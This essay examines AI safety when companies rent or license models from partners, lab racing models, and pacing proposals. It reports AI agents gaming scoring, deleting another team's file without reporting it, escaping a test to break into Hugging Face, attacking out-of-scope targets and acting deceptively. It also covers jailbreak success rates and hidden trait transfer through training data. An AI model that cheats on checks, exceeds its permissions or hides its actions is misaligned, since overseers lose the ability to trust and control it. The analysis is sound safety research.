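For a company that mainly wants good terms from its partner, closing the last few months of the gap is the hardest to justify. In the bargaining example, raising the fallback from 6 to 10 would earn the buyer another 2 units, the same as raising it from 2 to 6. But by the table's figures, closing a six-month gap takes almost four times as much computation, and the company would have to keep paying for it with every new generation of models. The expense makes sense for a company that expects to sell the model itself, or whose main product is in a field like programming, where customers leave for something slightly better.

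## Who controls safety when the model belongs to a partner

A company that buys its best models from a partner leaves most decisions about their safety to that partner. How much control the company keeps depends on what it has access to. An API customer can only send requests to the developer's servers, while a licensee has its own copy of the weights, as Cursor does with Kimi K2.5. The developer, which trained the model, also has the training data, the records and the earlier versions.

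### What each kind of company can change

| Action | API customer | Licensee with the weights | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect training | Reads what the developer publishes | Can study the weights, but sees the data and methods only if the contract allows it | Has all the records |
| Test before release | Can test before using the model in its own product | The same, with more freedom to probe the model's internals | Can test at every stage, including during training |
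| Retrain | Only through a fine-tuning service, if the developer offers one | Can fine-tune, but can't repeat the pretraining | Can change any stage |
| Add filters and limit permissions | In its own product | In its own product | For everyone who uses its servers |
| Monitor use | Its own users | Its own users | All traffic on its servers, but not copies that others run |
| Refuse or delay release | Can stay on an older version until the developer retires it | Can keep an older version as long as the licence allows | Can withhold the model from everyone |

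The API customer's most useful power is probably setting what an agent is permitted to do. An agent without permission to delete files can't delete them, whichever model runs it. The customer can also have a person approve risky actions, and suppliers often insist on this. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure OpenAI Service*, for example, required customers to provide meaningful human oversight. A customer can therefore be responsible for the behaviour of a model it can't retrain.

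The developer of an open-weight model gives up much of its control when it publishes the weights. It can't monitor the copies, add a filter to them or withdraw them if someone finds a serious fault.

### Inherited safeguards and inherited faults

Testing costs much less per customer when the developer does it once for everyone. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, a customer that tries it 100 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the fault (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The customer would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance, and more to find out whether a repair had worked. Few customers could hire specialists in biological weapons to check what the model would tell a terrorist.

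The safeguards that customers inherit vary widely. The security start-up Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to talk models into breaking their safety rules. In November 2026, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 20 times would have about a 6% chance of succeeding at least once against the first model and 91% against the second. A small company that rents GPT-6.1 Terra gets its safeguards without having to build them.

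Customers also benefit when a developer refuses to release a model. Because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, they did not have to discover its deceptive behaviour themselves.

But a customer that upgrades can also inherit a new fault. Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) used simulated cybersecurity tests to see whether the model would attack targets outside the test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that it attacked such targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on. AISI published these results on 28 September, when the model was already on sale.

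The institute had switched off the filters OpenAI uses to block such activity, to see what the model would attempt without them. An API customer normally gets the model with the filters. A licensee that runs the weights on its own servers could get the fault without the filters, unless the licence includes them or the licensee builds its own.

A customer can partly correct a model's behaviour with instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved it, for example by finding a published solution online. The strictest instructions, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the models' tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated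 more when told not to. Kouremetis works for Dreadnode, a company that sells security products, but the result fits the table above. Removing the remaining cheating would probably take retraining, which an API customer can do only if the developer offers it.

### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The choice of partner can affect safety more than any instructions the customer writes. In early December 2026, Gray Swan published a comparison of how often 20 models cheat when they work as agents. Cheating includes tampering with the program that scores the work, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting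 it.

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds that open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most.

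Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a buyer has to check the particular model as well as the company. This matters for firms that save money by sending easy tasks to a cheap model, because they have to catch its mistakes. If the model cheats in a way that passes their checks, the work will look finished.

These rates are also evidence that a company doesn't make its AI safer just by building the model itself. SpaceX and Google controlled every stage of training for Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and those models cheated most. A company less skilled at alignment than OpenAI or Anthropic might well have a safer product if it rented a model from one of them.

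The exact order near the top means little. Gray Swan averages results from 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so nearly all of Fable 5.2's 4.1% could come from a single scenario. One cheat in five attempts at one scenario produces a score of 0.8%. Grok's 50.9% is much harder to dismiss because it requires some cheating in at least 13 scenarios.

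Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which prevents developers from training on them but also prevents buyers from checking whether the items resemble their own work. The rates don't distinguish harmless shortcuts from destructive ones, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Results also depend on the task. In Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests, all but one of the models cheated under the basic instructions. AISI counts an action as cheating if it breaks an explicit rule or goes outside the task's scope. It treats its rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor it uses can miss cases. A buyer would do best to use Gray Swan's figures to rule out the worst models, then test the rest on its own tasks.

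Cheating can have consequences beyond a badly done task. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. InternetUA also cites Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously.

### Traits that pass through training data

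Companies that distil a partner's model face another problem, because some of the partner's faults may end up in their own weights. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that this can happen even when the training data look harmless, an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated and extended the experiment, which works like this:

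1. The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves a certain animal, such as cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers.
3. They throw away any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and keep 10,000 examples.
4. They fine-tune a student model on the numbers, without the instruction about the animal.
5. They ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 differently worded prompts 100 times each.

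After training on the teacher's data, the student sometimes names the teacher's favorite animal far more often than before, even though a reader would find no mention of that animal in the data. Cloud and colleagues found this effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but only for a few animals in a small Qwen model.

Nief and colleagues found more animals that work, but also found that the effect is fragile. They used low-rank adaptation, the cheap technique from Sernau's memo. The rank is the width of the two thin tables that it trains. Before training, 8.9% of the Qwen model's answers mentioned a wolf. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the share depended on the rank:

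| Rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that mention a wolf | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. They also found no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier removed the effect by excluding from training the tokens on which the teacher and student would have made different predictions.

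The effect also depends on the instructions that precede the conversation. Nief and colleagues trained one Qwen student with an opening line telling it that it was ChatGPT. When they tested it with the same line, 97.9% of its answers mentioned a wolf, compared with 13.0% with no opening line and 0.9% with Qwen's usual line. A safety tester who used the wrong opening line would have concluded that the student had learned nothing. A company that fine-tunes on a partner's outputs should therefore test its model with the instructions it will use in the product, and with several others.

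I would not expect this to be the main danger for most companies that distil.

The teacher and student in these experiments were versions of the same model. A company that copies a rival usually starts from a different base model, so the results don't show that a trait would pass from the rival's model to its own. Ordinary cheating is a more likely problem. A developer that distils a coding model often keeps only the answers that pass an automatic test, including those that pass by cheating. At the average rate in Kouremetis's basic condition, more than a third of the answers kept would teach the student to cheat.

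### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

Partners can also share decisions about release. Microsoft and OpenAI did this through a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose processes they established in 2021. Microsoft said in 2023 that the two companies had jointly defined capability thresholds, and that a model that crossed one needed a review before its first release or before either company put it into another product. They used the process for several models, including GPT-4.

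The board doesn't seem to have controlled every use of GPT-4. In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had quietly tested the model on users in India in 2022, through its Bing search engine. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* relays the account, which draws on internal documents and more than 100 interviews. Microsoft reportedly went ahead against OpenAI's advice and without the board's clearance. Windows Central says OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, but doesn't make clear whether that included this one.

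If the report is right, the partner using the model took the risk and the developer urged caution, the reverse of what a customer usually worries about. It also shows the weakness of a joint board, because once Microsoft could run GPT-4 in its own product, OpenAI could object or go to court but couldn't switch the model off as it could for an API customer. Such a board needs either a technical way to stop a release or a penalty large enough to deter one.

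### What Microsoft took on as a developer

Microsoft can no longer leave safety work to OpenAI when it trains its own models. It had already voluntarily committed to some of this work, promising that before release, independent outside experts would try to break any new, highly capable model it trained (Microsoft, 2023).

Microsoft's current *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers five dangerous capabilities: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, advanced autonomy, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Microsoft first runs general tests of reasoning, software engineering and similar skills during and after pretraining, after post-training and before deployment. If a model does well enough to cause concern, specialists try to draw out its most dangerous abilities and rate each risk as low, medium, high or critical. Microsoft must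 reduce any high or critical risk to medium or low before release, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it can't.

Microsoft's executives make the final decision, so the promise depends on whether they are willing to delay a product the company has spent heavily on. How the rule will work for autonomy is also unclear. A model gets a high rating if it can complete a range of tasks that would take a person several days, or most coding tasks at an expert's level. Microsoft can train a model to refuse questions about nerve agents without disappointing many customers, but people buy coding agents for their autonomy. Microsoft may have to rely on tight permissions and monitoring, and argue that these lower the risk even though the model keeps the capability.

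Microsoft has not yet set levels for loss of control, meaning a model that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down. In February 2026 it was still researching how to test for this risk and how much of it to accept. Until it decides, it is unclear when this risk would trigger the promised pause.

The framework also covers another developer's model if Microsoft fine-tunes it with more than a third of the computation that went into the base. If Microsoft doesn't know that amount, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Cursor's work on Composer 2.5 would have exceeded the threshold, since it took several times as much computation as Moonshot's base. Lighter fine-tuning would not, although even a small amount can weaken a model's refusals. Microsoft's broader rules for responsible AI still apply to models below the threshold.

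In September 2026 Microsoft added a draft of how its models should behave. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* runs to 37 pages, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, and took five to six months to prepare, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Hennis (2026), in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second*, describes the main rules:

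- The code outranks the policies of the business that deploys the model, which outrank the user's preferences.
- A model must never resist interruption, correction or shutdown, or hide its actions from human auditors.
- Autonomous work needs an agreed stopping point, and the model needs new permission to continue past it.
- Text in files, on web pages or from other AI systems carries no authority by default, so an instruction hidden on a web page should have no effect.
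- A model should fail at its task if success would seriously violate the code.

The last rule addresses the behaviour that Gray Swan measured. An agent that can't free enough space without deleting another team's file should stop and report that it failed.

Microsoft said in September that it was not using the draft to train its models, and that a revised version would guide development from 2027. The draft therefore probably had little influence on the models it released in November. Kouremetis's results also suggest that getting models to follow a rule is harder than writing it, because models cheated even when their instructions forbade it in detail. Microsoft can train its models to follow the code, which gives it an advantage over customers, who can only instruct them to.

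Microsoft has built considerable testing capacity. It has published a model card, a summary of a model's capabilities and limits, for its image generator MAI-Image-1. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts more than 100 operations in 2025 by the internal team that attacks its AI products, 50% more than in 2024. Microsoft also worked with ten outside firms on general risks and with eight firms and government institutes on specialised ones, such as biological and cyber weapons. These counts measure how much testing Microsoft does, but a buyer choosing between MAI Code 2 and GPT-6.1 Sol needs to know how often each model cheats or breaks its rules on the same tasks.

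All of this costs money and may slow Microsoft down. When Suleyman announced the superintelligence team, Axios asked him about the risk that stricter safeguards would make Microsoft's models costlier or less efficient than its rivals' (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*). He called it "a difficult one to manage" and said Microsoft would still pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. A company trying to catch up has a strong reason to cut testing short, a choice it wouldn't face for the model itself if it rented from a partner.

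Microsoft's new control also extends only to its own models. Hennis notes that the code doesn't cover other developers' models that Microsoft uses or hosts, and Copilot still relies partly on OpenAI's models. A business that uses Copilot may get answers from a model trained to follow Microsoft's rules in one feature and from a model trained to follow OpenAI's in another, and it has to ask Microsoft which model each feature uses.

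## Whether fewer frontier developers would make AI safer

A lab trying to catch up has a reason to cut its safety testing short, which gives the labs it is chasing a reason to do the same. If that pressure is strong, the world might be safer with fewer frontier developers, even though buyers would have less choice.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns this argument into a mathematical model in which *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

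A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, skill mostly decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely. It stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

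*se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

The risk of disaster is 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies their formulas, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, to two, three and eight teams, the possible counts of frontier companies in late 2026.

| Teams | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
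|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 8 | 75% | 78% | 78% |

In every column, risk rises with the number of teams. It also rises from left to right, because a team that knows a rival is close behind takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. The percentages depend entirely on the chosen values of *μ* and *e*, so they are not forecasts.

Adding a team can reduce the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and *μ* is 4, the risk is 4.7% with two teams, 3.1% with three and 21% with eight. Only weak teams take large risks in this case, and a third team makes it less likely that the winner is weak. With eight teams, the extra competitive pressure outweighs that benefit.

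In the formula for the first column, enmity and the number of teams appear only as a product, so halving the enmity lowers the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams. Eight labs would be as safe as four if they cared half as much about who won. The model therefore supports cooperation between labs as much as it supports having fewer of them.

### Testing the assumptions

In the model, one lab wins the race, and only that lab can cause a disaster. So far, though, several labs have taken turns in the lead. A lab can also do harm without winning, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. If each lab had an independent 2% chance of a serious accident each year, the chance of at least one accident in a year would be about 6% with three labs and 15% with eight. This is a simpler reason to prefer fewer labs, but it assumes that additional labs would be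 as careless as the existing ones. A race with a single winner would be more realistic if self-improving AI gave one lab a lead that no other lab could close.

The evidence that safety slows developers down is mixed. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its behaviour and had nothing to replace it with until November, which was a real but small setback. However, Gray Swan found that models from the two leading labs cheated least. This fits the version of the theoretical model in which each team knows its own capability and the strongest teams have the most room for precautions. It fits equally well with the view that customers want AI models that don't cheat, so a lab loses nothing by training them well. If the second explanation is right, the number of labs matters much less than the theoretical model implies.

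People seem to behave roughly as the model assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice gave faster progress and a higher immediate payoff but added to a risk that could reach 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The experiment and an accompanying model suggest that early momentum, the opponent's behaviour and fear of falling behind lead to unsafe choices, not just attitudes to risk.

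Every race had two players, so the experiment can't show whether a third would have made them more reckless. Players also bore the risks they took, as developers do in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier model in which safe developers are slower and pay an extra cost. In a real disaster, customers and bystanders would bear some of the harm, so a lab has less reason to avoid one than these participants had.

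*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view that the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing no matter what the others do. It argues that racing makes both a catastrophe and racing by rivals more likely. If the danger is large enough, a lab would rather slow down as long as its rivals do too. It would then need to know whether it can trust them, and inspections could help with that.

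### The dangers of having only a few

With few developers, a handful of executives make decisions that affect everyone. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a New York Times report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Another lab would not have prevented that, but it would have given worried customers and employees an alternative.

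Products built on the same model also share its faults. Suppose ten hospitals use ten different models, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, all ten will practically never fail together. If all ten use the same model, they fail together one day in a hundred. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when the shared model fails, no hospital can help another.

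Shared faults also make models less effective at checking each other's work. If two models each got 10% of answers wrong and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 1% of answers. If the second model repeated half of the first one's mistakes, it would miss errors in 5% of answers.

Adding developers doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent, however. Nearly every model in Kouremetis's cybersecurity tests cheated. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have all disclosed cases in which models under test reached outside systems. Each company trains its own models, yet similar faults appeared, perhaps because the companies use similar methods. More developers would reduce the risk of shared faults only if they took a different approach.

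Collusion is also easier among a few firms. Suppose *n* firms share a monopoly's profit equally. A firm that undercuts the others takes nearly all of the profit for one period and gets nothing afterwards, because the agreement collapses. If a firm values next period's profit at a fraction *d* of this period's, keeping the agreement pays when

(1/*n*) ÷ (1 − *d*) ≥ 1, or *d* ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Three firms need *d* to be at least 0.67, and eight need 0.875. An agreement to develop AI more slowly has much the same structure, so if labs can easily cooperate on safety, they can also easily cooperate on prices.

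### Amodei's plan for pacing

By the summer of 2026, the leaders of rival labs were openly discussing a slowdown. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident led OpenAI to pause its training, and that Altman said the industry might have to pace development.

Anthropic's chief executive made the fullest proposal in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face agents had behaved in a way that would be catastrophic in more capable agents. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

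Amodei doesn't want to stop training. He thinks calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. Current models are informative enough, in his view, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished model.
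2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. Having evaluators inside a lab makes the other steps more credible, because rivals can't see for themselves whether the lab has secretly started a larger training run. The arrangement comes from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

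*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) moved from voluntary steps towards legislation, proposing a law with five elements. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, have the models tested and audited, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely, and it would pace the frontier as a whole. Under a related proposal, a lab would wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it internally for AI research. Because the wait targets the intelligence feedback loop, it could also keep a leader from pulling away from its competitors. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks.

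Amodei also hopes a good example will spread, which he calls a "race to the top". He says when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a safety practice, those companies become more interested in it. He admits this works best for a company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. The argument gives Anthropic a safety reason to do what it would already want to do for commercial reasons, which makes outside checks on the company more important.

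### Limits based on log-perplexity

When OpenAI published its log-perplexity values in November, Pachocki proposed that labs adopt common limits based partly on this measure. Each lab would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Microsoft was the first to respond, publishing scores for its own base models, but this is a much smaller commitment than accepting a limit.

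Anthropic published its own curve on 4 December, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objected to using this measure alone. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, compared OpenAI's log-perplexity with Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
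| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable because of reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out Kaplan's two other objections. A lab could change its training to worsen the score without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

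Kaplan would also track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures are harder to reduce to one number, but they are more directly related to the dangers a limit is supposed to prevent. A limit on log-perplexity alone might still slow progress. Ivanov estimates from open-weight models that it could at most halve the rate, if closed labs behave the same way.

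Publishing scores seems to conflict with the racing model, where knowing rivals' progress usually raises the risk. But the increase can be small. In the table above, three teams that know their own capabilities face a risk of 50%, which rises to 53% if they also know each other's. When teams are less hostile, sharing can even lower the risk. If *μ* is 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk for three teams falls from 63% to 53%. Armstrong and colleagues also point out that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

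In the model, the dangerous information is how far the leader is ahead of the next team. Labs can avoid revealing much of this. Anthropic measured its scores on its own data, so rivals can see from the curve how its progress has changed over time, but not how far ahead or behind it is. Embedded evaluators could confirm that a lab was within a limit without telling its competitors anything else. If the labs want both a working agreement and less pressure to race, private verification looks better than a public scoreboard.

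### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is much looser than what Amodei or Pachocki proposed. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, SpaceX's AI arm. According to Mascellino, the accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

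- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the others' reports and makes sure the company fixes problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord does not limit capabilities or speed, and it creates no legal duties, although it says laws might eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

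Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the accord and circulated a draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. The accord has no penalties or timetable. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but neither company signed.

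Their absence from the accord is weak evidence about their safety standards, and Microsoft already has its own framework for testing models before release. But both companies train large models and sell other labs' models through their clouds, so the accord leaves out two of the firms best placed to enter the frontier. An agreement among the current leaders could not control the pace of development unless it included such firms.

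### Rules that protect the companies already there

Zuckerberg's role illustrates the common objection that established companies will write rules newcomers can't afford to follow. If evaluators, audits and a board committee cost $50 million a year, that would be little more than 0.1% of Anthropic's current spending on computing, but more than the estimated cost of the final training run for Thinking Machines Lab's first model.

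Amodei proposes exempting small companies behind the frontier, a point that Lawfare says he makes repeatedly. This helps a start-up building a modest model. An entrant would lose the exemption as it approached the frontier, but by then it would be spending enough to afford $50 million. The harder problem is that a model behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Z.ai's open-weight model, for example, could build complete cyberattack tools. A law that exempted every developer a few months behind the frontier would not cover such models, so the exemption should depend on what a model can do as well as on its developer's size.

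Antitrust law is another obstacle. It generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict output or technical development, and an agreement to slow AI development could do that. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Regulators have good reason to be wary of giving the labs special permission. Frontier models quickly lose sales to newer ones, so slower releases would let each model earn money for longer. The labs could therefore profit from an agreement even if they did no extra safety work.

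A narrow exemption could cover safety limits and exclude prices, customers and wages, and evaluators could confirm that the labs used the extra time for safety. A limit set by law would be simpler because the labs would not need to agree on it among themselves, and Microsoft and Amazon would also have to follow it. The limit would still need regular review, because if it stayed in place after the danger had passed, it would only protect the leading companies.

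### How easy entry would have to be to defeat an agreement

No American law can bind a Chinese lab. Amodei wants the United States to seek an agreement with China while keeping its export controls, and he welcomed a hotline between the two governments for reporting AI incidents. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on 2 October that the president had turned down calls for closer cooperation.

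An outsider can limit how much an agreement delays the frontier. Suppose the leaders slow to a fraction *p* of their normal pace, while an outsider *L* months behind continues at a fraction *q* of that pace. The outsider catches up after *L*/(*q* − *p*) months, and by then the frontier is (1 − *p*) × *L*/(*q* − *p*) months behind where it would have been. The table assumes that the leaders slow to half their normal pace. Ivanov's estimate suggests that a log-perplexity limit could slow them no further than this.

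| Outsider's lag | Outsider's pace | Time until it catches up | Delay to the frontier by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 100% | 6 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 75% | 12 months | 6 months |
| 3 months | 62.5% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 7 months | 100% | 14 months | 7 months |
| 7 months | 75% | 28 months | 14 months |

If the outsider keeps its normal pace, the delay equals its original lag, however much the leaders slow down. An agreement among the leaders could then produce a delay of about three months, based on Moonshot's lag, or seven months if the average Chinese lag is a better guide. Both are shorter than the year or two Amodei wants.

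The agreement could last longer because followers depend partly on the leaders. If American labs released fewer new models, Chinese labs would have fewer to copy, and they would still be short of chips. For the leaders to gain a year against a lab three months behind, that lab's pace would have to fall to 62.5% of normal. That is possible if distillation is as important as American officials say, but nobody has measured how fast these labs would progress without it.

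A company starting from nothing is a smaller threat to a slowdown agreement that lasts only a year, because even xAI and Microsoft needed about a year or more to get near the frontier. But xAI did so while OpenAI's pretraining was barely improving, and a deliberate slowdown would similarly make it easier for newcomers to get close.

The computing power for a single run may not keep new entrants out either. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that it trained most of its 2026 models, including some at the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP each. At the cost per operation estimated for MAI-Base-2, 10²⁶ FLOP would cost roughly $140 million to $300 million. Entry is slow because such a run also requires experiments and staff, which cost far more. If researchers' knowledge or AI tools cut the time needed to enter to a few months, the leaders could no longer control the pace of development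 by agreeing among themselves.

They would then need to get the newcomers to join or find a way to restrict the newcomers' computing power. Nvidia supplies most of the likely entrants, so its signature on the accord could eventually matter more than some of the labs'. But the four layers of control apply to companies that train and deploy models, and they don't limit whom Nvidia can sell chips to. Nvidia's influence over Chinese labs is also shrinking as DeepSeek moves more of its work to Huawei.
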